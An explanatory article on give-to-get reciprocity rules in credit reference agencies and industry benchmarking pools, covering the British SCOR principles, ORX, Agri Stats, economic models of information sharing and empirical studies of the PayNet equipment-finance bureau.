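# Give-to-get reciprocity rules in credit bureaus and industry benchmarking consortia

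## What a give-to-get rule is and where it is used

A give-to-get rule, or reciprocity rule, gives a firm access to its industry's pooled data only if the firm supplies data of its own, and only in line with what it supplies. The plainest example is consumer lending. A bank that receives a loan application wants to know what the applicant owes other lenders and whether they pay on time, but the bank's competitors hold those records. In Britain, the bank can consult them through a credit reference agency (called a credit bureau in most countries), a company that pools lenders' records of how borrowers repay. In return, the bank must supply records of its own borrowers. According to SCOR's *Principles of Reciprocity Questions and Answers* (2006), a guide from the Steering Committee on Reciprocity, the industry body that writes the British rules, a new lender signs a contract to supply its records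 within three months of first using the pool. A lender that stops supplying them loses access to other lenders' records.

Under a give-to-get rule, a firm must contribute data to a shared pool to get access, and the more it contributes, the more it can see. ABCUL's *Principles of Reciprocity* (2024), a guide for British credit unions, states the rule for matching access to contribution: "You must contribute the same level of data which you use." Some pools require a contribution but don't match access to its level. ACA International, the American trade association for debt collectors, sends a free quarterly report to each member company that signed up and entered its figures by the deadline. The company must enter new figures each quarter to get the next report.

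The British rules also include a completeness rule, which requires lenders to contribute all the data they have at the level they have chosen, not just a selection. Without it, a lender could report the borrowers it would be glad to lose and withhold data on those a rival might want.

### The parts of an arrangement

Any pool that runs on these terms combines data from its members, who also draw on it. An operator collects the submissions, puts them into a common format and sends results back. The operator may be a commercial company, such as a credit reference agency, or an association that the members own. An access rule states what a member must contribute to receive a given output. The operator also needs a way to check submissions and a sanction for members who fall short, usually loss of access.

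Checks and sanctions can be simple. An organiser of benchmarking groups for retailers, interviewed in Total Retail's *Two industry veterans share their insights on using Benchmarks & Best Practices*, described dropping participants every year, some for answering perhaps 15 of 100 survey questions and others for sending in the previous year's figures. Answering so few questions is free-riding, which means using the pool while contributing nothing, or less than the rule intends. Sending old figures may be laziness, but if a firm does it to hide its current position from rivals, it is strategic misreporting, which means submitting false, degraded or selective data to protect an advantage. An operator who sees only the submission may have trouble telling the two apart.

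Members often pay as well as contribute, but under a give-to-get rule they cannot gain entry by paying alone. American credit bureaus took in $3.5 billion in 2002, nearly all of it from charges for access to reports, according to *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting in America* (Hunt, 2005), a history by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

### What the pools hold and what members get back

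A credit bureau keeps a file on each borrower. The American file that Hunt describes identifies the borrower and lists each account's type, opening date, credit limit or loan amount, balance, and whether payments were on time. It also includes public records, such as bankruptcies, and a count of recent inquiries by lenders. It does not show which applications lenders turned down.

Lenders divide this material into negative and positive data. Negative data are records of missed payments and defaults. SCOR's *Principles of Reciprocity* (2018), the fortieth version of the current British rulebook, counts an account as delinquent once it is at least three months in arrears, and as in default once the lender considers the relationship with the customer to have broken down. Positive data are the remaining records, which cover accounts in good order and their balances and limits. Under these definitions,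 even a payment one month late counts as positive data.

The distinction matters because positive data considerably improve a lender's predictions. *The Structure of Information Sharing and Credit Access* (Turner, Varghese and Walker, 2008) cites a simulation by Barron and Staten using American data. A lender aiming to keep defaults at or below 3 per cent could accept 39.8 per cent of applicants if it saw only negative data, and 74.8 per cent if it saw both kinds. Such simulations remove entries from full files and rescore the applicants, so they measure what the data add to a scoring model, not how lenders and borrowers would behave under another system. Turner and colleagues clearly favour fuller reporting, though they cite comparable results from several countries.

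A benchmarking consortium is a group of firms that pool operating data so that each can compare itself with the rest. Summaries from the operator are often enough for this comparison. The Construction Industry Institute (CII), based at the University of Texas at Austin, offers aggregated results and does not share its raw data with any outside organisation.

Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collects figures from American chicken, pork and turkey processors. The government's antitrust complaint, in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that the company's weekly reports set a processor's prices beside national averages and rank them against competitors' prices for the same products, and that another report ranks companies by profit margin per animal and per pound. It also alleges that the policy behind these reports, which it calls "give-to-get," required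 each processor to share complete data for each of its facilities.

Banks and insurers run a third kind of exchange, in which members get back records of individual events with the names removed. ORX, an association of financial firms, does this for operational-risk losses, which are losses from causes such as fraud, processing errors and failed systems. Members can learn from a loss without knowing which bank suffered it, but a credit bureau cannot protect a lender's customer list in the same way because a credit record is useless without the borrower's name.

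### How the practice arose

London traders were exchanging the names of bad payers by the late eighteenth century. The oldest recorded group, according to Quartz's *Meet the gossipy 18th-century deadbeat hunters*, is the Society of Guardians for the Protection of Trade Against Swindlers and Sharpers, which dates from 1776. Its 1812 roster lists roughly 550 members, including watchmakers, flour merchants and pharmacists. Most members did not compete with one another, so they probably lost little by sharing warnings about customers. In 1801, a group of London tailors formed the Mutual Communication Society, which brought together men in a single trade. It had an early completeness rule that made members swear to report without delay anyone "unfit to trust".

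American credit bureaus appeared in the late nineteenth century, mostly as cooperatives or non-profit ventures of local merchants who pooled their customers' credit histories. According to Hunt, a trade association founded in 1906 connected these local pools by setting common formats and selling its member bureaus a form of scrip, which they used to pay one another for reports from other cities. Membership grew from fewer than 100 bureaus in 1916 to 800 in 1927, and had doubled by 1955. Computers then gave larger bureaus an advantage. By the 1980s, each of the three largest covered practically every American borrower, and by 2005 about 30,000 lenders and other sources were adding over 2 billion items to the files every month.

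British lenders wrote down their reciprocity rule after discussions in the 1990s with trade associations and regulators about how firms might use consumer information in lending and marketing decisions. The finance industry set up a committee, SCOR, to maintain the resulting principles. In 2006 its members were eight trade associations and three credit reference agencies, according to SCOR's *Credit Data Sharing Governance* (2006), a letter to subscribers. *Credit reporting*, a page from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), summarises a market study that found SCOR ineffective at driving change and at acting transparently. The FCA called for a more representative body to replace it.

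Banks began pooling data on operational losses because of the Basel II capital accord, then in preparation. Under the accord, a bank that could model its own operational risk might hold about 25 per cent less capital against it than a bank using the standard method. Deutsche Bank's head of operational risk explained in *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*, a trade-press article published before the ORX consortium launched, that even a large bank had too few loss records for this modelling. Twelve banks formed the consortium, according to *ORX database expected early next year* (2002), while a later profile, *ORX*, lists ten founding institutions and dates the founding to 2002. The founders planned from the start to have a give-to-get rule, under which a bank would see data only for the categories of business for which it had submitted its own loss history.

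### Other ways to run a pool

An industry that wants shared data can also give everyone access to it, sell access, or rely on a law that requires firms to report.

Full open access is rare among competing firms because a firm that can read the data anyway has no selfish reason to supply any. The closest examples come from government. The *Data Charter*, which sets the terms of a benchmarking service created by Britain's Infrastructure and Projects Authority (IPA), distinguishes "data providers" from registered "data consumers", so supplying and using are separate roles. A closed pool can also give the public limited access. ORX keeps its global loss data for members but publishes a summary on its website, most recently the *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026).

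Selling access works when the operator can gather the information without its customers' help. The New York merchant Lewis Tappan did this in 1841. According to a book excerpt on the history site Bunk, correspondents around the country mailed him reports on local businesses, his clerks copied and edited them, and he sold the results to anyone with an interest in the firm concerned. By that August he had 133 subscribers, who did not have to share their own records to buy reports. A lender's internal payment records are much harder for an outsider to collect, so an operator that needs them depends on its members.

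Many benchmarking services charge a fee but reward organisations that contribute data. ASAE's *Benchmarking*, a page from the American society for association executives, advertises a pay survey whose participants get $200 off the full report, half the price for a participating member. An organisation that contributes nothing can still buy the report without the discount, so the pressure to contribute is much milder than under exclusion.

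One operator can distribute different reports on different terms at the same time. When the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement of the case in 2026, it noted that Agri Stats's subsidiary Express Markets issues less detailed price reports to all interested parties. The settlement, as filed in May, would also require Agri Stats to offer most of its remaining information for sale to the public, so a fee would replace the give-to-get rule for most of what the company distributes.

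Compulsory reporting removes a firm's choice about whether to share data. Hunt notes that lenders in several developed countries shared no consumer credit information until a law required it. Many governments also run public credit registries. Turner and colleagues describe these as tools mainly for supervising banks, used to check whether the financial sector is sound and its reserves sufficient, with easing lending a secondary aim. A firm that withholds data from a compulsory pool risks a state penalty even if it has no use for the pool, whereas the threat of exclusion under a give-to-get rule motivates only firms that want to see the data.

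### Where industries differ

In the United States in 2005, each source of credit data supplied an average of about 67,000 items a month, so a lender that suddenly reported nothing would stand out at once. Bank losses are less frequent but still common. *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*, a news item on the association's first five years, gives 63,554 events from 36 institutions. That is about 350 a year for each institution if all 36 belonged throughout, and more if some joined later.

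When events are rare, it is hard to tell whether a member that reports nothing is withholding data or has nothing to report. SCOR met a small version of this problem with lenders that share only defaults. A lender launching a new mortgage may have no defaults to report for months. The committee accepts this as in effect a "nil" return, a statement that there is nothing to report, provided that the lender has supplied acceptable test files and can send data each month. It can do so because a mortgage book of any size will eventually produce defaults. There is no such assurance in an industry where each member expects one grave event in several years, and a pool of serious safety incidents at competing AI developers would have the same problem.

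Industries also differ in whether anyone can check a submission against an outside source. Borrowers can read their own credit files and have good reason to dispute a false default, but less reason to report a missing one. Agri Stats took data directly from processors' general ledgers and audited them, according to the Federal Register. The retailers' survey groups had only the answers participants chose to give, and could check them only by looking for implausible ones.

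Who is harmed by exclusion also depends on the setting. A lender without access to the credit pool makes worse loans and bears much of the loss itself, so the threat of exclusion gives it a reason to contribute. But the rule may also shut out people who could never have contributed. The government alleges that Agri Stats refused its reports to workers and to the grocery stores and restaurants that buy meat, while the processors they negotiated with had them. A restaurant chain has no slaughterhouse data to share, so it could not have qualified.

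## Why rivals withhold data and how conditional access changes the choice

A firm may prefer to withhold its data because supplying records takes staff time and software, and because competitors can use the records to win customers. For example, a lender that reports a borrower who always pays on time shows every other bureau member whom to approach. Jappelli and Pagano (2005) explain in *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* that each lender would like to exploit the others' records without disclosing its own.

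### The choice in numbers

Four amounts decide whether a firm contributes. Call the value of access *A*, the cost of supplying data *c*, and the business lost to rivals who see the data (the disclosure loss) *d*. A firm outside the pool may also lose business to members who know more than it does. Call that loss *e*. Under a give-to-get rule, a contributor ends up with *A* − *c* − *d* and an outsider with −*e*, so a firm should contribute if

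*A* − *c* − *d* > −*e*

Suppose access to the pool is worth 10 to a firm, supplying data costs it 1 and disclosure loses it 6. Suppose also, for now, that outsiders lose nothing. If anyone can read the pool, the firm gets 10 by withholding its data and only 3 by contributing, so it withholds. If its rivals are in the same position, they withhold too, and there is no pool to read. Under a give-to-get rule, contributing still brings 3 but staying out brings 0, so the firm contributes. The rule doesn't reduce the disclosure loss, but it removes the option of getting the 10 without contributing.

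If disclosure loses the firm 12 instead, contributing leaves it at −3, so it joins only if staying out would lose it more than 3. If better-informed members would take 4 of its business, for example, the firm does better to join and lose 3. It would still be better off if the pool did not exist, since it would then lose nothing. High membership is therefore weak evidence that members profit from a pool. Some of what members lose may go to their customers, who get better offers once more firms know enough to bid for them.

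| Terms | Firm contributes | Firm withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Open access, disclosure loses 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Give-to-get, disclosure loses 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Give-to-get, disclosure loses 12 | −3 | 0 |
| Give-to-get, disclosure loses 12, outsiders lose 4 | −3 | −4 |

### Why a pool may never start

The value of access depends on how many others have joined. In a pool drawn from eleven identical firms, each member gains 1 from every other member's data, loses 0.6 for each other member that sees its own, and pays a flat cost of 1 to supply data. When all eleven belong, each gets 10 − 6 − 1 = 3, as in the first example. But a firm that joins an empty pool loses 1. A newcomer still loses 0.2 if two members have already joined, and gains 0.2 if three have.

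Full membership and no membership are therefore both stable. No firm gains by joining first, and once all have joined, a firm that left would see its payoff fall from 3 to 0. The first three firms must join at an immediate loss and trust that others will follow. A higher cost of supplying data makes it harder to get started. If the cost is 3 instead of 1, a firm gains by joining only after eight others have joined.

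A give-to-get rule does little to solve this problem, because a firm loses nothing by being excluded from an empty pool. Founders can solve it by committing together, as the banks that set up ORX did, or by starting small. Jappelli and Pagano, in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets: The European Experience*, observe that credit bureaus tend to begin with local lenders. Lenders in one town probably see many of the same applicants, so a pool with few members may still be useful. Each new member then makes the pool more useful to the rest, which gives other lenders more reason to join. Jappelli and Pagano describe the industry as a natural monopoly, in which bureaus tend to consolidate.

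### Models of sharing between rivals

Economists first studied the problem for firms in general, and many early results were discouraging. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) models a few firms facing uncertain demand. Each firm observes a private signal of how strong demand will be, decides whether and how fully to reveal it, and then chooses how much to produce. In the only equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its choices alone, no firm shares its signal. Roughly, a firm that expects strong demand does not want its rivals to expand too.

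Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the Incentives for Information Sharing*, concluded that the firms in an industry never all want to share information unless they can also cooperate on strategy afterwards. He thought this unfortunate because society does best when firms share information and then compete.

Rivals may still share under other assumptions. Kirby (1988), in *Trade Associations as Information Exchange Mechanisms*, modelled an exchange in which firms share on a quid pro quo basis. If each firm's costs rise steeply enough as it produces more, every firm does better by sharing than by keeping its information private, and sharing is an equilibrium. Consumers also gain on average. Results vary between models, but *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1993) covers nearly all the earlier ones as special cases and derives a few simple principles for when firms want to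 share.

In *Trade Association Disclosure Rules, Incentives to Share Information, and Welfare*, Vives (1990) compared two access rules in a model where a trade association shows pooled information either to all firms or only to those that contributed. He found that open disclosure destroys the incentive to share, while disclosure limited to contributors preserves it.

Vives assumed an industry in which no single firm is large enough to affect the whole market. This excludes the strategic reasons for secrecy, such as a rival's reaction to one firm's figures, so the disclosure loss is close to zero and free-riding is the main remaining obstacle. His result supports the first worked example well, but it applies much less to the case in which the disclosure loss is 12, or to an industry with four or five large competitors.

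Even the result on free-riding depends on the setting. *The Perils of Sharing Information in a Trade Association* compares the same two policies for retailers buying from one manufacturer. If the wholesale price is fixed from outside, the retailers have an incentive to share their forecasts under both policies, so exclusion is unnecessary.

A rule that gets firms to share data may not benefit society. Vives found that when demand is uncertain, sharing increases the combined gains of firms and consumers if firms compete by choosing quantities, but reduces them if firms compete by setting prices.

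### What lenders gain from sharing

A credit bureau differs from these trade associations because its data concern particular customers, whom a rival can then approach. Pagano and Jappelli model this case in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993). In their model, each bank knows the local applicants but nothing about people who have moved in from elsewhere, so it faces adverse selection, meaning that the terms it sets for an average stranger attract too many bad risks. If banks exchange records, each can lend to newcomers as safely as to locals.

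The model implies that lenders have more reason to share data when the credit market is large, when technology makes exchange cheap, and when borrowers move often, which makes access to other lenders' data more valuable. Fear of competition from new entrants discourages sharing because lenders expect to lose more by disclosing their data.

In an earlier version of their paper, Jappelli and Pagano (1991) compared these predictions with the history of consumer credit. Lenders shared data widely in Japan, Britain and the United States, where households moved often and the credit market was deep, and very little in Belgium and Italy. The pattern fits the model, but the countries differed in many other ways that could affect lending.

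Sharing data can also change how borrowers behave. Padilla and Pagano's *Endogenous Communication Among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives* models a bank that alone knows which of its customers are good. The bank can later overcharge those customers because other banks cannot identify them. A business owner who expects this has less reason to work hard, and more borrowers default. If the bank commits to sharing what it knows, it exposes itself to future competition, and its customers try harder because they will keep more of the reward. The bank gains from fewer defaults but loses from sharper competition. A contract that makes continued access depend on continued reporting is one way for a bank to make its commitment believable.

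Sharing data can instead weaken competition. In Gehrig and Stenbacka's model, as summarised by Jappelli and Pagano, banks compete for new customers, who face switching costs. Banks compete harder to sign customers up because they expect to overcharge them later. Sharing removes that later profit, so banks compete less for new customers.

Sharing more data does not always help lenders either. Padilla and Pagano (1994), in *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device*, show that pooling only past defaults can bring larger efficiency gains than pooling everything lenders know. If banks share only defaults, anyone who defaults looks like a bad risk to every other bank, so borrowers have a strong reason to repay. That reason weakens if banks also share evidence that a borrower is sound, because a single default then does less damage. Fuller records help lenders judge new applicants,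 though, so the best amount of data to share depends on whether lenders have more trouble choosing borrowers or getting them to repay.

### A third option: contributing false data

All of this assumes that firms tell the truth when they share. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem*, dropped that assumption in a model of two firms that choose how much to produce, each knowing its own costs but not its rival's. In this model, a firm that can mislead its rival always will. It can claim low costs, for example, so that the rival expects tough competition and produces less.

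Under a give-to-get rule, a firm can also submit misleading data instead of contributing honestly or staying out. Suppose the firm in the first example does this and loses only 1 to disclosure instead of 6. It gets 8, compared with 3 for contributing honestly, so without checks the rule gives firms a reason to submit data but not to make it accurate. If the operator refuses access whenever it detects false data, a firm that is caught loses the 10 that access is worth. Honesty is then the better choice only if the operator catches more than half of false submissions, though a lower detection rate would be enough if the firm also stood to lose future access.

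Ziv's solution for data that nobody can verify is a costly signal, an expense that is worth it to a firm only if its report is true. The benefits of sharing exceed the cost of the signals in some cases but not others. Rivals can cut this cost considerably by paying each other instead of wasting the money.

### PayNet as a test

PayNet opened in 2001 as a credit bureau for American equipment finance, the loans and leases that firms use to get trucks, copiers, computers or farm machinery. Until then, lenders regularly agreed to contracts without knowing whether the applicant had kept up payments on a similar one. *How voluntary information sharing systems form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2022) used PayNet's records to study when lenders joined and what happened to them and their borrowers.

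PayNet applies a strict give-to-get rule, which Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021) describe in the working-paper version of their study. A lender that joins must share all its past, present and future credit files, and PayNet sells nothing to non-members. Members can buy files only one at a time, so a lender cannot join, copy the database and leave.

PayNet also discourages cheating by drawing records directly from each lender's computer systems, auditing them, comparing them with other lenders' reports and public filings on collateral, and expelling members that misreport. Liberti and colleagues believe these measures prevent the kind of credit rating manipulation that Liberti, Sturgess and another co-author had earlier found in a compulsory scheme. Credit files do not name the lender behind each contract or show interest rates, so lenders lose less by disclosing their data.

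The study was possible because PayNet required lenders to share past files, which showed how they had behaved before they joined. The researchers drew 20,000 borrowers at random and followed all their contracts with PayNet lenders from 1998 to 2014, more than 400,000 contracts. The data cover 218 lenders that joined at different dates between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest in the industry.

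Liberti and colleagues could not directly observe what a lender expected to gain or lose from sharing, so they used the rate at which borrowers left their lenders as a proxy. They divided the country into markets, each combining one of 23 types of equipment with one of nine regions. In a typical market, about 3 per cent of borrowers left their lender each quarter, roughly half the rate in retail banking or credit cards. The researchers took a low rate to mean that private information was protecting existing lenders from competition, so those lenders had much to lose by sharing and lenders hoping to enter the market had much to gain from their files. Low switching can have other causes, such as satisfied customers, but two alternative measures, market concentration and the share of borrowers with only one lender, gave similar results.

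#### Who joined early and who waited

The 23 lenders that joined in 2001 and 2002 tended to have large portfolios spread over many regions and types of equipment. Such lenders usually rely more on statistical models, which improve with more data, than on personal knowledge of each borrower. Borrowers already switched lenders often in the early members' own markets and rarely in the markets these members might enter.

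The early lenders had to share data before they knew what they would get in return, and PayNet might have failed for lack of members. Wells Fargo told a trade magazine at the time that "somebody has to take a leap of faith".

To separate these influences, the researchers estimated how each one affected the time until a lender joined, which averaged 5.2 years. Lenders joined about 1.5 years earlier if switching in their home markets was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between lenders. The same increase in switching in markets they might enter delayed joining by about 1.6 years. Small lenders, specialists in a few types of equipment and lenders with a large market share waited longer. So did those already expanding quickly without the bureau's help.

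These results fit the inequality well. Lenders joined when they stood to gain more from access and lose less from disclosure. After joining, they entered 20 per cent more new markets a year than before and chose markets with lower switching, which suggests that they had joined for the access.

*Economics of Voluntary Information Sharing*, a 2018 draft by Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, gives more direct evidence that the files themselves mattered. It covers 207 lenders and follows what happened when a newcomer brought its records into the pool. If a farm-equipment lender joined, for example, existing members could see its files but similar lenders outside the pool could not. Existing members' lending in the newly covered markets rose by 7.4 per cent for each standard deviation of extra coverage, while non-members' lending there did not change. Members' lending did not rise in response to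 new files about unrelated equipment, as it might have if members were simply growing faster than other lenders.

#### What staying out cost

A lender that stayed out of PayNet could lose borrowers when another of their lenders joined. If a firm borrows from two lenders, and one joins in 2005 and the other in 2009, other members can see the firm's payment record from 2005 and make it an offer. Liberti and colleagues found that the chance of such a firm leaving the lender still outside in any quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, almost 25% of the average rate.

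Outsiders were hurt more as the bureau gained members. According to the working paper, a doubling of membership in an outsider's home markets raised the share of its borrowers who left each quarter by 0.5 percentage points and cut its market share by about an eighth. The share of its contracts in arrears also rose by 0.5 points, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. The regressions use natural logarithms, so an exact doubling would have about seven-tenths of each effect. The customers that outsiders lost probably included some of their better ones.

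Lenders joined the credit bureau sooner when more of their competitors already belonged. This was especially true of lenders that were losing borrowers at a high rate, because they had less to protect by staying out. Citibank compared the bureau to a cash-machine network. If a bank opens its machines to other banks' customers, its own customers can use the other banks' machines in return, and any bank outside the network is at a disadvantage.

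PayNet's growth therefore resembles both the second and last rows of the table. Some lenders joined to reach new markets, while others may have joined mainly because staying out had become worse. The researchers did not measure lenders' profits, so it is impossible to say how many would have preferred a market with no bureau.

#### Which borrowers gained

For borrowers, the researchers compared the three years before a credit file first appeared in PayNet with the three years after. The lender decided when to join, so a borrower could not choose when its file was disclosed. The average borrower's total credit rose by 3.2 per cent and its number of lenders by 5.2 per cent, relative to firms in the same industry whose files were not yet in the bureau.

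The average combines gains for good payers with losses for bad ones. Credit grew by 8.6 per cent for borrowers that had never been more than 30 days late in the previous three years, about two-thirds of the sample. It fell by 9.7 per cent for the rest, and by 17.2 per cent for borrowers with a payment more than 90 days late. The extra credit for good payers came from new lenders, as one would expect if the files had helped rivals to find them. Gains were larger where more lenders had joined.

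Late payment became less common after disclosure, mainly among borrowers with poor records. Padilla and Pagano's account of default-sharing predicts this, but lenders were also giving these borrowers less credit, which may have made their debts easier to repay.

### Learning what rivals offer

A credit file also reveals something about the lender. PayNet's files show the size and length of each past contract, so a member that opens enough of them can work out what its competitors are offering. *Learning about Competitors* (Darmouni and Sutherland, 2021) studied whether lenders used this information.

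The study covered 44 lenders and 54,290 contracts made within a year before or after the lender joined the bureau. After a lender joined, the gap between its contract lengths and the bureau's average for similar equipment shrank by 6 to 7 per cent. Some lenders lengthened their contracts and others shortened them, so they were moving towards their rivals' terms rather than following a general trend to longer or shorter contracts.

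The average change was about one month. On a typical $20,000 loan over 37 months, cutting the term by one month raises the monthly payment from $678 to $693, roughly the same effect as raising the interest rate from 15 to 17 per cent. Lenders usually change terms in six-month steps, so the average reflects a few large changes more than many small ones.

A lender might change its terms because it learned something about the borrower from a credit file. To account for this, Darmouni and Sutherland studied repeat customers and found the same effect among borrowers with only one lender, whose files contained nothing new to that lender. They also compared contracts that a member and a non-member made with the same borrower in the same period, and found that the member's terms were closer to the bureau average. Lenders with large market shares or in concentrated markets reacted less or not at all.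 Darmouni and Sutherland conclude that lenders were mostly learning what terms they needed to offer to compete.

Members therefore learn their rivals' terms in exchange for revealing their own. If a lender has won customers with unusually long contracts, other members may copy them. Seeing each other's terms could in principle help lenders collude, which is partly why PayNet withholds interest rates. Liberti and colleagues found no sign of collusion. As membership grew, more borrowers switched lenders and the largest lenders' market shares fell.

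Matching rivals may have hurt lenders. Among those that joined PayNet before the financial crisis, contracts made just after joining fell into arrears during the crisis more often than those made just before joining. Darmouni and Sutherland suggest that lenders neglected future risks, either because competition had become fiercer or because they relied on shared information and gathered less of their own. Darmouni and Sutherland could not check how interest rates changed, because PayNet does not collect them.

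### The missing comparison

No one has observed a comparable bureau that dealt with the same lenders without a give-to-get rule. The PayNet studies measure what happened when lenders joined a pool that excluded outsiders, demanded old records, hid lenders' names and took data straight from their computers. They don't separate the effect of exclusion on PayNet's growth from the effects of the other features. Under open access, the lender still outside in 2007 could have read the same files as its rivals and might have lost fewer customers. It would also have had less reason to join, and only theory is available to judge whether enough other lenders would have contributed anyway.

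Unlike PayNet, the commercial data companies already serving this market, Dun & Bradstreet and Experian, did not require lenders to share reciprocally. Neither had collected the loan performance records that PayNet later gathered. This would fit the idea that lenders share such records only in exchange for others, but the two companies may not have tried hard to get them.

The sample also leaves out lenders that never joined, because PayNet's files don't contain their contracts, so every "outsider" in the study was a future member. A lender with loyal customers and no wish to expand may have stayed out permanently and lost very little, so the study may overstate how much lenders across the industry lose by staying out. Lenders did not join at random, either. Darmouni and Sutherland partly address this by looking at what existing members did when others joined, a decision those members did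 not control.

PayNet also succeeded, so its records cannot show how often a give-to-get rule fails to get a pool started. A pool that fails to attract its first few members leaves no database to study. A bureau that changed its access rule but kept the same members, data and checks would be a much better test.

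## How credit bureaus match access to contribution

PayNet let American equipment lenders see credit files only if they handed over all of their own. British lenders can choose how much to share for each product they sell. SCOR's *Information Sharing Principles of Reciprocity* (2018), version 40 of the British rulebook, sets out what they get in return. Lenders were still working under the Principles in February 2026, when the FCA wrote in its consultation paper, *Credit Information Market Study* (2026), that it expected a new governing body to adopt and review them.

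Under the core rule, the third of seven principles, subscribers (firms that share data through a credit reference agency) receive records of the same level as those they contribute, and they should contribute all they have at that level. However, a lender shares a record only if it has given the customer the required notice and considers the record accurate enough. The accuracy condition keeps bad data out of the pool, but a lender that wants to hide some accounts could use it as a plausible excuse.

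A lender's level depends on the kind of data it supplies, not the amount. A building society that reports all of its 5,000 loans in full can see the same records about a loan applicant as a bank that reports 5 million. Small lenders therefore get far more records than they give. If access depended on volume, the largest lenders, which already know the most borrowers, would also see the most records.

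### Levels of subscription

A full subscriber reports every account in a portfolio, usually at least once a month, whether the account is in good order, in arrears or in default. A default-only subscriber reports only accounts in default and normally sees only other lenders' defaults in return. SCOR makes an exception for banks, which can also see delinquent accounts (those at least three months in arrears).

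Firms that buy unpaid debts from lenders have separate terms. A debt purchaser may have only defaults to report, but it can see full data if the original lender reported the portfolio in full and the purchaser keeps the records up to date. If the purchaser has supplied only default data on an account, it may use the full data only to manage arrears. SCOR agreed to give debt purchasers access to full data after a proposal from the Debt Buyers and Sellers Group, according to TransUnion's *Debt Buyers to Receive Full Credit Data on Customers*. They may not use the data for marketing or to decide which debts to buy.

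Lenders choose a level for each portfolio. A portfolio may be a whole product, such as credit cards, or one brand or type within it, such as cards for people with poor credit records. A lender with a profitable card business can therefore protect its best card customers and still share everything about its loans.

A default-only subscriber gets that protection but makes worse decisions about card applicants. In the American simulation described earlier, a lender with both positive and negative data could accept nearly twice as many applicants as one with negative data alone. British figures may differ, but the comparison suggests that default-only access is a large disadvantage.

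Credit bureaus can match access to contribution account by account. If a lender shares only accounts opened after 1 January 2009 because older customers never received the required notice, it can normally use shared data to manage only those accounts. SCOR lets such a lender use scores based on positive data across its whole portfolio if it reports every default, reports positive data on all accounts opened in the previous 24 months and commits to trying to share more of its older accounts.

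### Joining and leaving

Because the three-month deadline starts at first use, a new subscriber can use the shared data before supplying any. For a new portfolio, the three months may instead start on the day the first account opens. The same deadline applies when an existing subscriber adds a product or moves a portfolio from default-only to full sharing.

Without this grace period, a new lender would have to make its first loans without seeing applicants' credit records, since it has no repayment records to offer until it has borrowers. But the grace period also lets a firm use the pool for three months without supplying anything. A firm gains little by planning to do so, because it will need up-to-date records on every later applicant.

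Before joining, a lender can ask an agency to test the shared data on past cases and estimate how much they would have improved its decisions. SCOR forbids live manual trials and any use of the test results for marketing, and an agency must anonymize any data it sends the lender to build a scoring model. The lender can therefore estimate the value of access, *A* in the earlier model, without getting that value before it contributes.

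When a lender stops sharing data, it loses access and the agency must remove the lender's live accounts from the files. Records of defaults can stay only if someone keeps the balances up to date. This makes joining less risky, because a lender can later withdraw most of its records, though rivals keep what they have already learned from them.

### A bank with two products

Suppose a bank reports its personal loans in full but only the defaults on its credit cards. Anna has four accounts with other lenders. The table shows which of her records the bank may see if she applies to it for a loan, and which it may see if she applies for a card.

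| Anna's account elsewhere | Type of data | Loan application | Card application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card, £4,700 owed on a £5,000 limit, always paid on time | Positive | Visible | Hidden |
| Car loan, one month in arrears | Positive | Visible | Hidden |
| Catalogue account, four months in arrears | Delinquent | Visible | Visible, because the lender is a bank |
| Old store card, in default | Default | Visible | Visible |

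Now suppose Anna has only the credit card and the car loan. If she applies for a loan, the bank sees that she is near her card limit and behind on her car payments, but if she applies for a card, it sees neither problem. The bank accepts this extra risk on every card applicant to keep its rivals from seeing its own good card customers.

If Anna takes the loan and the bank then wants to offer her a card, it still cannot use full data, because the permitted level depends on the product it is offering, not the one she already has. The bank may retrieve her file once to consider her for several products, but it must limit the data for each product to that product's level. The agency normally applies these limits, but a bank may instead take the data into its own systems and filter it there, subject to audit.

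SCOR gives a similar example of a lender that shares full data on loans and cards but only default data on mortgages. After approving a loan, the lender can use a score based on full data to offer the customer a card, but only a score based on default data to offer a mortgage. To offer a savings account, which involves no credit to report, it can use only public data. A single score to guide both card and mortgage offers must use default data alone, so sharing full mortgage data would improve the lender's card offers as well as its mortgage offers.

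### Holding back part of a record

Some banks share data on their current accounts but withhold customers' overdraft limits. These banks are not allowed to see the limits that other banks report for individual accounts, but they may still use general scores and summaries that take those limits into account.

For example, if Anna has a £2,000 overdraft limit at another bank, this bank cannot see the limit, but it can use a score that the agency calculated with the limit included. The penalty is therefore mild, because the bank loses a detail it might want for its own models but keeps part of that detail's value in predicting whether Anna will repay.

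The rule for data on card behaviour is stricter. Card issuers can choose to share extra data on how customers use their cards, but an issuer that does not share these data cannot see them in other issuers' records. The data include a marker for accounts on a promotional rate, which helps a lender tell whether someone makes minimum payments because the rate is low or because they cannot afford more.

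A lender with no cards has none of the extra data to share, but it may still see them and use them for its other products. A card issuer may do the same if it shares the extra data, or commits to share them, on all its card portfolios. SCOR contrasts these lenders with an imaginary Bank E, which has two card portfolios and shares the extra data on neither. Bank E cannot use the data for its cards, loans, current accounts or mortgages. A lender that launches its first card and withholds the data would likewise lose access for all its products.

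SCOR gives lenders time to adjust after a merger. Suppose Bank A shares the extra data on all its cards and uses other issuers' data to assess mortgage applicants. If it merges with a bank that does not share on all its cards, the combined group fails the sharing test, and Bank A's mortgage business would otherwise lose access at once. Bank A may instead continue for 12 months, or for up to 24 if the whole group commits to sharing. After that, a group that still fails the test may use the extra data only for the card portfolios on which it shares such data.

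### Limits on use

Subscribers may use shared data only to prevent excessive borrowing, bad debt, fraud and money laundering, and to recover debts and trace debtors. Equifax, one of the three main British agencies, repeats these limits in its own data-sharing policy. SCOR has allowed some uses that only loosely fit these purposes, such as checks on job applicants, but it tightly controls marketing, which could do the most harm to the lenders that supplied the data.

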